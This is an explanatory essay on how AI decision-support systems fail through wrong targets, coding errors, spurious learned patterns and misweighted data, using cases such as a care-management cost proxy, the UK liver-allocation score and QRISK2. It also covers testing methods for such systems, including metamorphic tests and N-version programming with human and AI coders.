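# Software safeguards against faulty algorithms, spurious patterns and badly weighted old and new data in AI decision-support systems

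## What decision-support systems do and how they go wrong

A decision-support system is software that gives a person scores, rankings or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use these systems to identify the patients most likely to deteriorate, child protection agencies to choose which families to visit, and armies to list possible targets. Some systems follow rules that experts wrote by hand. The rest use machine learning, in which a computer works out a formula from past cases. Either kind can have a faulty algorithm, which computes something other than what its users need. A learned formula can also rely on a pattern that held in the old data but fails in use. Both kinds can weight old and new data badly, by relying on outdated facts or giving too much weight to recent events.

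Decision-support systems can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what comes next, or recommend an action, and one system may do several of these (Blanchard and Bruun, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, 2025). A decision-support system that makes a false identification does harm only if a person believes it and acts, whereas an autonomous weapon can strike on the same error with nobody intervening. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) makes a similar distinction in medicine. Software may offer a clinician a prioritised list of treatments and stay outside the rules for medical devices, but only if its makers do not intend it to replace or direct the clinician's judgement.

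Hospitals, armed forces and fire departments already use these systems. In 2024, 71% of US acute-care hospitals reported having predictive software built into their patient records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe US forces moving from trials of such systems to wider operational use, most recently in Iran. Fire departments were early users. New York's adopted them because it had 300,000 buildings to monitor and could inspect 50,000 a year, according to Route Fifty's *How FDNY uses analytics to find potential fire traps* (2013). The City of New York's *Risk Based Inspections (RBIS)*, a public dataset last updated in September 2025, lists the dates and locations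 of such inspections.

### From stored records to a decision

An invented city has 1,000 buildings and a fire department that can inspect 50 of them a month. The city's record for each building includes its use, its age, whether it has sprinklers, what inspectors found last time, and a few photographs. Software turns each record into features, such as the number of floors or the brightness of a photograph, which are the inputs to a calculation. A base algorithm then turns the features into a score. It may be a fixed formula (two points for missing sprinklers, one for every floor above the fourth) or a trained model, in which a learning procedure has set the points by fitting them to past cases with known outcomes, called the training data. The outcome that the model learns to predict is the target, or label. When nobody can measure the outcome that matters, the builders choose a measurable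 stand-in, called a proxy. The software sorts the buildings by score and lists the top 50 for a fire chief, who sends out the crews.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a tool used in an American county by social workers who decide, within minutes, which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses past child welfare records to compute a score from 1 to 20, which predicts the child's risk of being removed to foster care within two years. Removal is a proxy for harm to children, which the agency cares about but has no reliable record of.

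The cut-off does more work than its place in the sequence suggests. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, write down what happens when an agency has B places to give and serves ranked bands of cases in order. Everyone in a band that fits within B gets a place. In the band where the places run out, each case has the chance

P = (B − number of cases in higher bands) / (number of cases in this band)

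and every case below that band has a chance of zero. If the city's top band holds 30 buildings and the next one 40, each of those 40 has a chance of (50 − 30)/40, or one half, and the other 930 buildings have none. Put one extra building into the top band by mistake, and the chance of each of the 40 drops from 0.5 to 0.475. An error that lifts one building takes an inspection away from others, whose own scores may be perfectly sound.

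The chief can strike buildings off the list and add others, but the list still strongly influences the decision, since no chief will study the 950 buildings that are not on it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Blanchard and Bruun likewise observe that target lists influence what an officer looks at in the first place.

Grimon and Mills tested how much an algorithmic score influences people who are free to ignore it. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, teams of social workers could see the score for some families but not for others. They consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions. With the score, they investigated different families at the same overall rate, and children's hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%. Investigations of high-scoring children did not rise, so the workers were not following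 the score. Notes from their discussions suggest instead that it drew their attention to other information about the family. The result is encouraging, but a faulty score would influence decisions in the same way.

People who rank low in a decision-support system may never have their case decided by a human. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) describes a large US county that refers people at risk of homelessness to housing providers from queues, with a risk score effectively determining each person's queue. People in the lower queues have almost no chance of getting housing this way, whatever a caseworker might think. Employers can also end up leaving decisions to software without noticing. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded, according to the legal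 publisher Chambers, that many are likely relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment.

Regulators have begun to give less weight to the mere presence of a human overseer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by requiring human involvement. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist on human intervention (EDPS (2026)), the value of oversight depends on how an organisation designs it and carries it out. The FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive task, because they will seldom have time. Overreliance on a system's advice is a separate problem from errors in the advice, and even careful users need the system's score to be sound.

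### How builders test a score

Before training, the builders set aside some past cases as held-out test data, which are not used to set the model's weights. After training, they compare the model's scores for these cases with what happened. Suppose that in one held-out month ten of the city's 1,000 buildings had a fire, and that the model flagged the 50 buildings it scored highest, including four of those ten. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases (here, buildings that burned) that the system flags, which is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged. The model flagged 46 of the 990 buildings that did not burn and left 944, so its specificity is about 95%. This high figure is weak evidence that the model is good, because any model that flagged exactly 50 buildings in a month with ten fires would have a specificity between 94.9% and 96%.

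Both measures depend on where the line falls. A third, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers every possible line. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the city's ten buildings that burned with each of the 990 that didn't gives 9,900 pairs. If the building that burned has the higher score in 7,920 of them, the AUROC is 0.80.

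The AUROC can also mislead in this kind of work. Suppose a model ranks 50 buildings that did not burn at the top and the ten that did burn directly below them. Each of the ten outscores 940 of the 990 others, so the AUROC is 0.95, but the month's inspection list includes none of the buildings that burned.

All these figures apply to the distribution the test cases came from, which is how often each combination of inputs and outcomes occurs in a given place and period. Testing a model on last year's buildings in one city shows how well it works for that city and year. The first caution that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives military commanders is that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

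Real test data are also incomplete. Paterson, New Jersey, has come close to building the invented city's system. DSSG's *Improving Fire Safety Through Prioritized Fire Inspections*, the report of a data science fellowship, describes a model that picks 100 properties a month for the fire department's attention. On held-out data from June 2025 to June 2026, it made 1,200 picks. Inspectors had visited 344 of them and found severe violations in 29%, or about 100. Those made up 66% of all the severe violations the department found that year, compared with 56% for the best simple rule. The model beat the rule, but only on known violations. Nobody knows the state of the other 856 picks, and DSSG rightly warns against treating them as safe. The department had also concentrated its inspections on properties with active complaints and registered violations, so the test data probably over-represent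 buildings that somebody had already complained about.

### Four faults in one ranking

The invented city could go entirely wrong in this way. It wants to prevent fires, but it has only ten a month to learn from and hundreds of complaints about blocked stairwells and dead alarms, so the builders make complaints the target. The model then ranks buildings, perhaps very accurately, by how likely their tenants are to complain. Tenants who fear eviction keep quiet even when their wiring is worse, and their buildings fall in the ranking. A held-out test will not expose the problem, because the builders will check those scores against complaints too. The fault lies in the base algorithm, a term that here includes the choice of what to predict. Using a proxy is not in itself a fault, but it causes trouble when it diverges from the real goal. Paterson's model predicts violations rather than fires,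 and the foster-care score, which also used a proxy, helped social workers protect children.

Suppose the city now chooses the right target and adds photographs to the features. Fire crews photograph buildings after fires, often at night, while inspectors take their photographs by day on routine visits. Dark photographs in the archive are therefore associated with fires, and the learning procedure gives points for darkness. This is a spurious pattern, a link between a feature and the target that holds in the training data but not in all the settings where the system is used. The pattern also holds in held-out photographs from the same archive, so testing on them will not expose the problem. In use, the system will rank a safe building higher because an inspector happened to photograph it on a December evening, and a dangerous building lower because it was photographed at noon. Each setting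 with its own distribution, such as one photographer's routine, one hospital or one year, is a separate environment. The link between darkness and fire is specific to the environment in which crews take photographs after a fire.

The other two faults concern time. A warehouse by the canal became flats two years ago, but its record still lists its use as "warehouse". Even if the formula and the learned weights are right, the system scores the building as a place where nobody sleeps. This is a stale record, a stored fact that was once true and no longer is. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of CFD's Annual Fire Prevention Inspections and Tests* (2025), for example, found that the fire department's prevention bureau does not maintain a complete and accurate inventory of buildings.

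The opposite error, recency over-weighting, is giving new data more influence than their relevance and quantity justify. Suppose the city has five districts, each with 200 buildings and about 24 fires a year, and one district has three fires in a week. A score based only on that week puts the district's rate at 156 fires a year, while five years of records, including those three fires, put it at about 24.5. If the software uses the one-week score, all 200 buildings in the district move into the top band and each has a 50/200 chance of an inspection, while the other 800 buildings have none. Yet if fires occur independently, some district in the city will have a week with three or more fires about three times a year by chance. People are also prone to this error, and CSET lists recency bias among the habits of mind that users bring to these systems.

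### Why the same symptom needs different repairs

The four faults look alike to the fire chief because in each case crews go to safe buildings while others burn. The effect of the obvious remedy, retraining the model on newer data, depends entirely on which fault the city's system has.

Retraining a model that predicts complaints only makes it better at predicting complaints. Whether retraining removes the link learned from the night photographs depends on the new data. If the city now photographs every building by day on a fixed schedule, the new data no longer contain the link and retraining removes it. If the crews work as before, retraining supplies more examples of the same coincidental link. Retraining can't correct the wrong field in the converted warehouse's record, so a clerk has to do it. Retraining may even spread the error, because if several such conversions burn, the model will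 associate "warehouse" with fire and raise the score of every real warehouse in the city. Refitting the model to the latest month will also build the unlucky week in the district with three fires into its weights.

Newer data help when the relations a model has learned no longer match the world, a change statisticians call drift. If scooter batteries charging in hallways now start the fires that kitchens used to start, a model trained before the scooters came will keep sending crews to the wrong addresses until someone gives recent cases more weight. But giving recent cases more weight also led to the city's recency over-weighting, and three fires in a week are too few to show whether the city is dealing with drift or over-weighting.

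## Faults in the base algorithm and how to test for them

Retraining cannot repair a base algorithm that computes the wrong thing, so its builders need other ways to find the fault. They may have chosen the wrong target, as the invented city did when it predicted complaints in order to prevent fires. They may have chosen a sensible target but written the wrong formula for it, for instance by leaving out part of the sum. Or the formula may be correct, but the programmers may have coded it wrongly. People have complained of all three faults in software that ranks or scores patients.

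### A wrong target: cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help allocate them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these products. The researchers had access, rare for outsiders, to the software's inputs, its scores, the target its makers had chosen and the patients' later outcomes. Their main sample, from one large academic hospital, held 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

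The researchers compared patients with the same score and asked whether they were equally ill. If H is a patient's health, measured for example by the number of active chronic conditions, and R is the score, a fair score should satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

so that the average health of the two groups is the same at every score. It was not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

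The fault came from the target, because the makers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year as a proxy for need. Sick people cost more, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are. Excluding race from the features did not help, because the disparity was in the costs the model was trained to predict.

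To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data with the same method, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs among these patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
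| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all these outcomes reasonably well, and a developer could justify any of the targets, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the last. The paper's best-known figure, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. That rise measures the size of the gap, and no rebuilt model has achieved it.

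Doctors had the final say over many of the places but corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to replace the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the features and the training procedure the same. By their measure, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

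### A wrong formula: the five-year limit in liver allocation

Since March 2018 the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to decide which adult on the waiting list should be offered most livers from donors who have died of brain death. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as a difference:

score = expected survival over five years with this donor's liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

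The compatible patient with the highest score gets the first offer, which the transplant centre may decline. Years of life gained is a reasonable aim for such a score, but the formula doesn't count any beyond five years.

In an invented example, two women aged 65 and 30 have equally damaged livers. Without a transplant, the older woman would on average live through 0.7 of the next five years and the younger woman 2.4. With one, each would live through 4.4. The score is the difference, 3.7 for the older woman and 2.0 for the younger, so the older woman gets the liver. Counting whole lifetimes can reverse the order. If the older woman would live 12 years with the liver and 0.8 without it, and the younger woman 35 with it and 3 without, the gains are 11.2 and 32 years. Most recipients survive most of the five years, so the first term of the score, expected survival over five years with a transplant,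 is nearly the same for everybody, and the ranking depends largely on who would die soonest without one. For this reason, the real scores favour patients over 60 above patients under 50 whose livers are equally diseased.

One can defend the limit. A patient who will die within months cannot wait for the next liver, while a younger one perhaps can, and then both live. Long forecasts are also guesswork: the original estimates for patients without cancer came from people who joined the list or had transplants between 2006 and 2012, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, and nobody can read a thirtieth year of survival from those. But these are arguments for ranking by urgency, or for admitting uncertainty, and a score that claims to measure benefit ought to make the choice openly. (A strict reader might call five-year benefit a wrong target. The border between target and formula isn't sharp,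 and the repair is the same wherever one draws it.)

The score uses one set of estimates for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, and another set for everybody else. At equal liver function, patients with this cancer survive for less time without a transplant. But because the two formulas are fitted separately, their predictions may not reflect this, and adding a tumour to a patient's record could raise the predicted survival on the waiting list and so lower the score. A low average score for cancer patients does not show whether this happens, since most of them join the list while their livers still work fairly well and have less to gain from a transplant within five years. Testing for the fault requires comparing scores for patients who differ only in whether they have the cancer.

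A formula can save lives overall and still put the wrong person first, so overall results cannot show whether it ranks patients correctly. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, an evaluation of the scheme's first two years, found that fewer people died waiting and that survival after transplant did not worsen. It also mentions signals that some patients may be at a disadvantage, which the scheme's monitors investigate.

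The score was still in use in autumn 2025. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025), the service updated its estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it gave zero weight to whether a non-cancer patient was in hospital. In the years since the scheme began, 6% to 12% of patients have died or become too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. The cancer share of adult non-emergency registrations fell from 20% to 17% between 2017/18 and 2024/25, but referral habits could explain the fall as well as the score could. The review also records that in September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an "unexpected and untested change" into the liver scheme. For eight days this altered the number of patients named on the matching list, even though the formula had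 not changed.

### Wrong code: the QRISK2 calculator

A similar error affected a QRISK2 calculator used in British general practice. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and doctors use it when deciding whether to offer statins. The software company TPP had built the calculator into SystmOne, its patient-record system. In April 2016, TPP found that the calculator had been misreading records and that scores going back to 2009 might be wrong.

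The QRISK2 calculator and SystmOne used different coding systems for diagnoses. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that TPP blamed missing clinical codes in the tool and errors in the table that translated the calculator's codes into SystmOne's. A relevant illness in a patient's record could therefore be left out of the calculation. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

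Geddes explained in *In full*, NHS England's letter to the practices, that the fault arose only when the calculator was filled in automatically from the record. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the same facts got the right score, and so did anyone who used the online version. Most errors were small, but they mattered when they moved someone across a treatment threshold. The threshold for statins was then a ten-year risk of 10%, and had been 20% until 2014. A patient whose score should have been 10.4% but came out as 9.7% might go without a statin, while an error of the same size at 30% would not change the treatment decision.

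MHRA (2016), a statement from the medicines and devices regulator, judged the overall risk to patients low. However, some wrong scores could not be corrected. Some patients who had started statins on a score above 10% now scored below it, but the statins had lowered the cholesterol reading used in the new calculation. The letter advised doctors to tell these patients that their untreated score was unknown.

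### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

A held-out test checks how well a model predicts its own target, and the care-management software predicted its target, cost, well. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were also close among the most expensive 5%. Independent review would not have helped, because the Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by cost when it evaluated ten widely used products of this kind, including this one.

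The liver score is also hard to test because it estimates how much longer a patient would survive with a transplant than on the waiting list, and each patient experiences only one of those outcomes. Testers can check predicted survival after transplant against people who had transplants, and predicted survival on the list against those who waited, but no record shows the difference between the two for the same patient.

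The QRISK2 formula that researchers had tested was sound. The fault was in the connection between the formula and the patient record, which a test of the formula does not cover. A doctor could not have spotted the fault by eye either, because a risk of 9% looks as plausible as one of 12%, and a patient who stays well for ten years is consistent with both.

Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle. For a payroll program, an accountant with a calculator can serve as the oracle. For a program that ranks 1,000 buildings by danger, no person or list can supply the correct ranking. Whether a building catches fire in the following months does not prove where it should have ranked. This is called the test-oracle problem, and the tests that follow are ways to work around it.

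### Testing without the right answers

Suppose the invented city uses the fixed formula from earlier: two points for missing sprinklers and one for every floor above the fourth. The simplest test checks the inputs before scoring. The builders write a schema, which lists what each field may contain, and the software rejects anything else. The sprinkler field, for example, must hold Y or N. In 130 records it holds "none" or is blank, and because the code adds two points only for an N, those buildings have been scored as if they had sprinklers. Units need a separate check. If one district records heights in feet, but the software assumes metres and divides by three to estimate the number of floors, a four-floor building 12 metres tall is entered as 39 and scored as having thirteen floors, which adds nine undeserved points. Comparing districts will reveal the error, because buildings in that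 district will appear more than three times as tall as those elsewhere. A height limit won't, because some buildings really are 39 metres tall. For a calculator like QRISK2, the equivalent check is to list every diagnosis code in the records that the translation table fails to translate, and to have a clinician review the codes it does translate.

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way whose effect is known and looks at how the output moves. The tester copies a building's record, changes the sprinkler field from Y to N, leaves everything else alone and scores both versions. If x is the original record, T(x) the altered one and s the score, the requirement is

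s(T(x)) ≥ s(x)

With the fixed formula, the tester can require the score to rise by exactly two points. With a trained model, the tester can usually require only that the score not fall. The tester runs this check on every building that has sprinklers and reads the code behind each failure. Reversing the order of the file, giving a building a new record number, or scoring it alone instead of with the other 999 should not change its score, and the tester can check all of this without knowing which buildings will burn.

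The liver score can be tested the same way. A tester can add a tumour to a patient's record, hold liver function constant, and check that predicted survival without a transplant does not rise. For QRISK2, a tester could have entered each patient twice, once from the record and once by hand. The two scores should have matched, but for the affected patients they would have differed. The care-management software is a harder case. Adding an illness would probably have raised its score, because illness costs money, so the software would have passed. A better test is to lower a patient's past spending and leave the diagnoses unchanged. The patient's need stays the same, so the score should too, but it would probably have dropped because past costs were among the software's inputs.

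The test is valid only if the tester is right about the effect. Owners who have been caught with a violation often repair the wiring, and their buildings may be safer afterwards, so a tester who treats a past violation as an added hazard could be testing for the wrong effect. Passing is also weak evidence, because a formula satisfies the inequality however little weight it gives a hazard. One that adds a hundredth of a point for missing sprinklers would pass for every building in the city.

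Monotonicity checks apply the same idea across the whole range of a feature. The tester takes 100 buildings, sets the number of floors in each to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40, and plots the 4,000 scores with one line per building. If taller buildings are harder to escape from and nothing else changes, no line should fall. Trained models often fail this check where data are sparse. If the archive holds only three towers above 30 floors and none of them has burned, the model may lower a building's risk score when the 31st floor is added. Developers can prevent many kinds of model from lowering the score as a feature increases, but should do so only where they would defend that relation to a fire officer. For example, risk may not rise steadily with a building's age if the city had its oldest blocks rewired.

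Comparing the model with a simple baseline shows whether its added complexity improves the results. The city ranks its buildings by one obvious fact, such as the time since the last inspection, and checks how many known violations this list and the model's list each identify. Paterson's model passed such a test by a modest margin. A model that loses to the baseline very likely has a fault. A model that wins by an implausibly large margin may also have one, since one of its features may leak the answer. Often the most useful step is to read the files of the 20 buildings that the two lists place furthest apart.

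To find out whether it should be predicting complaints at all, which none of these checks test, the city has to compare the ranking with several candidate targets. Suppose that, in a year of held-out data with 120 fires, the model trained on complaints lists 18 of the burned buildings before they burn, and a model trained on severe violations lists 41. The complaints model could do this badly on fires and still be far better at predicting complaints. The city should then follow Obermeyer and colleagues in checking whether buildings with equal scores are equally dangerous in each district, particularly where tenants are afraid to complain. Comparing targets need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets using 1,024 patients, 3% of the data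 available. The candidate targets can all miss the same dangerous buildings, though. A target built from known violations, for example, will favour the streets that inspectors already visit.

### Does a second program catch the first one's errors?

In the remaining test, called differential testing, someone else writes the program again from the same specification, and testers run both versions on the same cases and investigate every difference. This appears to solve the oracle problem, because each version's output serves as the expected answer for the other. In the 1980s some engineers proposed running two versions of safety-critical software on huge numbers of cases and assuming the output was correct wherever they agreed. A related design, N-version programming, runs several versions in service and takes a majority vote.

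If two programs each fail on one case in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will fail together on only one case in a million. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately, each wrote a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million further cases and compared their output with that of a program they had already tested heavily.

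The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that two or more fail on the same case is

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), the chance that none fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. By the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), that comes to about 127 cases in the million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of them eight versions failed at once.

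The shared mistakes were ones that capable people make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes. They answered the objection that students are not professionals by saying that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had written a version with several of the common faults.

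In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Agents running 23 language models wrote programs to the original specification in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 shared failures in a million cases, but there were 429. Many programs made the same geometric error, drawing the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the model or the programming language did not eliminate the error.

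Voting still reduced failures. On average, single programs failed 387 times and majority votes among three failed 131 times. But one bad version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it the average is about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that version. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, and groups with about that many failures account for nearly all the failures that remained. The vote gives the wrong answer when two of the three programs draw the wrong circle.

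Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected improvement.

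Language models also check each other's answers, but they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the pair had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give a third. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. A model that grades another will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge also went wrong in the same places.

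Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their panel of ten, made up of five open models with two styles of prompt each, had a correlation of 0.206, which makes it worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Three such opinions amount to 1.4. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones brought in more independent evidence, though a larger mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than those three models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

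A second program is therefore worth having, particularly to catch slips like the one in SystmOne, where even another route into the same formula would have exposed the error. It is unlikely to catch a misreading that any competent programmer might share, and it cannot catch a wrong target, because both programs take their target from the same specification. Before relying on agreement between the programs, the builders should measure how often they fail together. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples for this. In the city, a fire officer and a clerk could score a hundred records by hand from the written rules, including some with blank fields and odd heights, before seeing either program's output.

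## What makes a learned pattern spurious

A model with the right target and sound code can still go wrong because of a pattern it learned from the data. One example is the link between dark photographs and fires in the invented city, which holds in the city's archive but is useless for deciding where to send an inspector next month. Suppose the archive has one photograph of each of the 1,000 buildings. Of the 120 buildings that burned, 108 have a dark photograph, and of the 880 that did not burn, 88 do. So 55% of the buildings with dark photographs burned (108 of 196), compared with 1.5% of those with bright ones (12 of 804).

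Nearly everyone would call this pattern spurious. Researchers define the word in several ways, though, and the definitions give different answers in harder cases.

### Four definitions

In statistics, a link is spurious if it is not causal and comes instead from coincidence or from a third factor that influences both sides. The chance of an outcome Y differs between cases with different values of a feature X, but

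P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y)

where do(X = x) means that somebody sets the feature to x instead of merely observing it. Lighting a building for its photograph does not prevent a fire. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. The two go together because the moon's phase drives both, and changing the tide would not change the light. Yet a forecaster could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night. Of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 used a causal definition. The largest group, 126, objected to links that fail to generalise to new data.

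Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made that objection exact. They suppose that the data come from several environments. A feature, or a combination of features Φ(X), has an invariant link to the target if the same value goes with the same average outcome everywhere:

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every value h that occurs in both. A link that varies is spurious. In the city's archive, 55% of the buildings with dark photographs burned. If the city photographed buildings at random times before any fire, the figure would be about 12%, the same as for bright photographs. The answer depends on which environments one includes, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify them. No link would hold in every conceivable distribution.

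The counterfactual definition concerns the model's response to a change. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the time of day, and X(z) the photograph the city would have had if Z had been z and everything else the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

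for all z and z′. A model that scores the same building higher at night relies on a spurious pattern. Nobody can check this fully, because the city never has both versions of a photograph, but a metamorphic test that darkens the image comes close. Someone also has to decide beforehand what should not matter.

A shortcut is an easy cue that a model has learned in place of the intended one, so a spurious pattern in data that no model has used is not yet a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on systematically different data, where the intended rule still works. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners,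 so the network learned the positions. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), shortcuts arise when a cue is easier to learn than the intended feature, even if the intended feature predicts better. For example, a model might learn brightness instead of frayed wiring because brightness is a simple average over a photograph, while the wiring is a small detail in one corner.

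### Three harder cases

In the mid-1990s, a large US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler standard method. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

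Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but pneumonia patients with asthma in the data did die less often than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would take away the care that made their scores low. The project's researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, but they did not use the networks on patients because they could not see what else the networks had learned. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It found the asthma pattern again, and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain that the project had missed.

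Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from New York's Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A model could identify each image's source more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most parts of the image were enough by themselves to identify the source.

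Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined images. If each image that shows pneumonia is paired with each that does not, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH in about 73% of the pairs. A model trained on both hospitals' images to detect pneumonia reached 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

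The last case is an ordinary symptom such as a cough, which any doctor would take into account when diagnosing pneumonia, even though it is an effect of the disease and not a cause.

| Definition of spurious | Asthma and lower mortality | Hospital marks and pneumonia | Cough and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature has no causal effect on the target | Not spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| The link varies between environments | Depends on the environments | Spurious | Usually spurious, if only slightly |
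| The prediction changes with something that should not matter | Does not fit, since asthma should matter | Spurious | Not spurious |
| The model learned an easy cue in place of the intended one | Spurious, if the intention was to predict risk without hospital care | Spurious | Not spurious |

The causal definition misclassifies two of the three links. The asthma link is the most dangerous, but it doesn't count as spurious because asthma does influence survival through the care it prompts. The definition treats the cough as spurious because the disease causes it. The white patches that pneumonia leaves on an X-ray would be spurious for the same reason, and so would the links behind every other diagnosis a radiologist makes.

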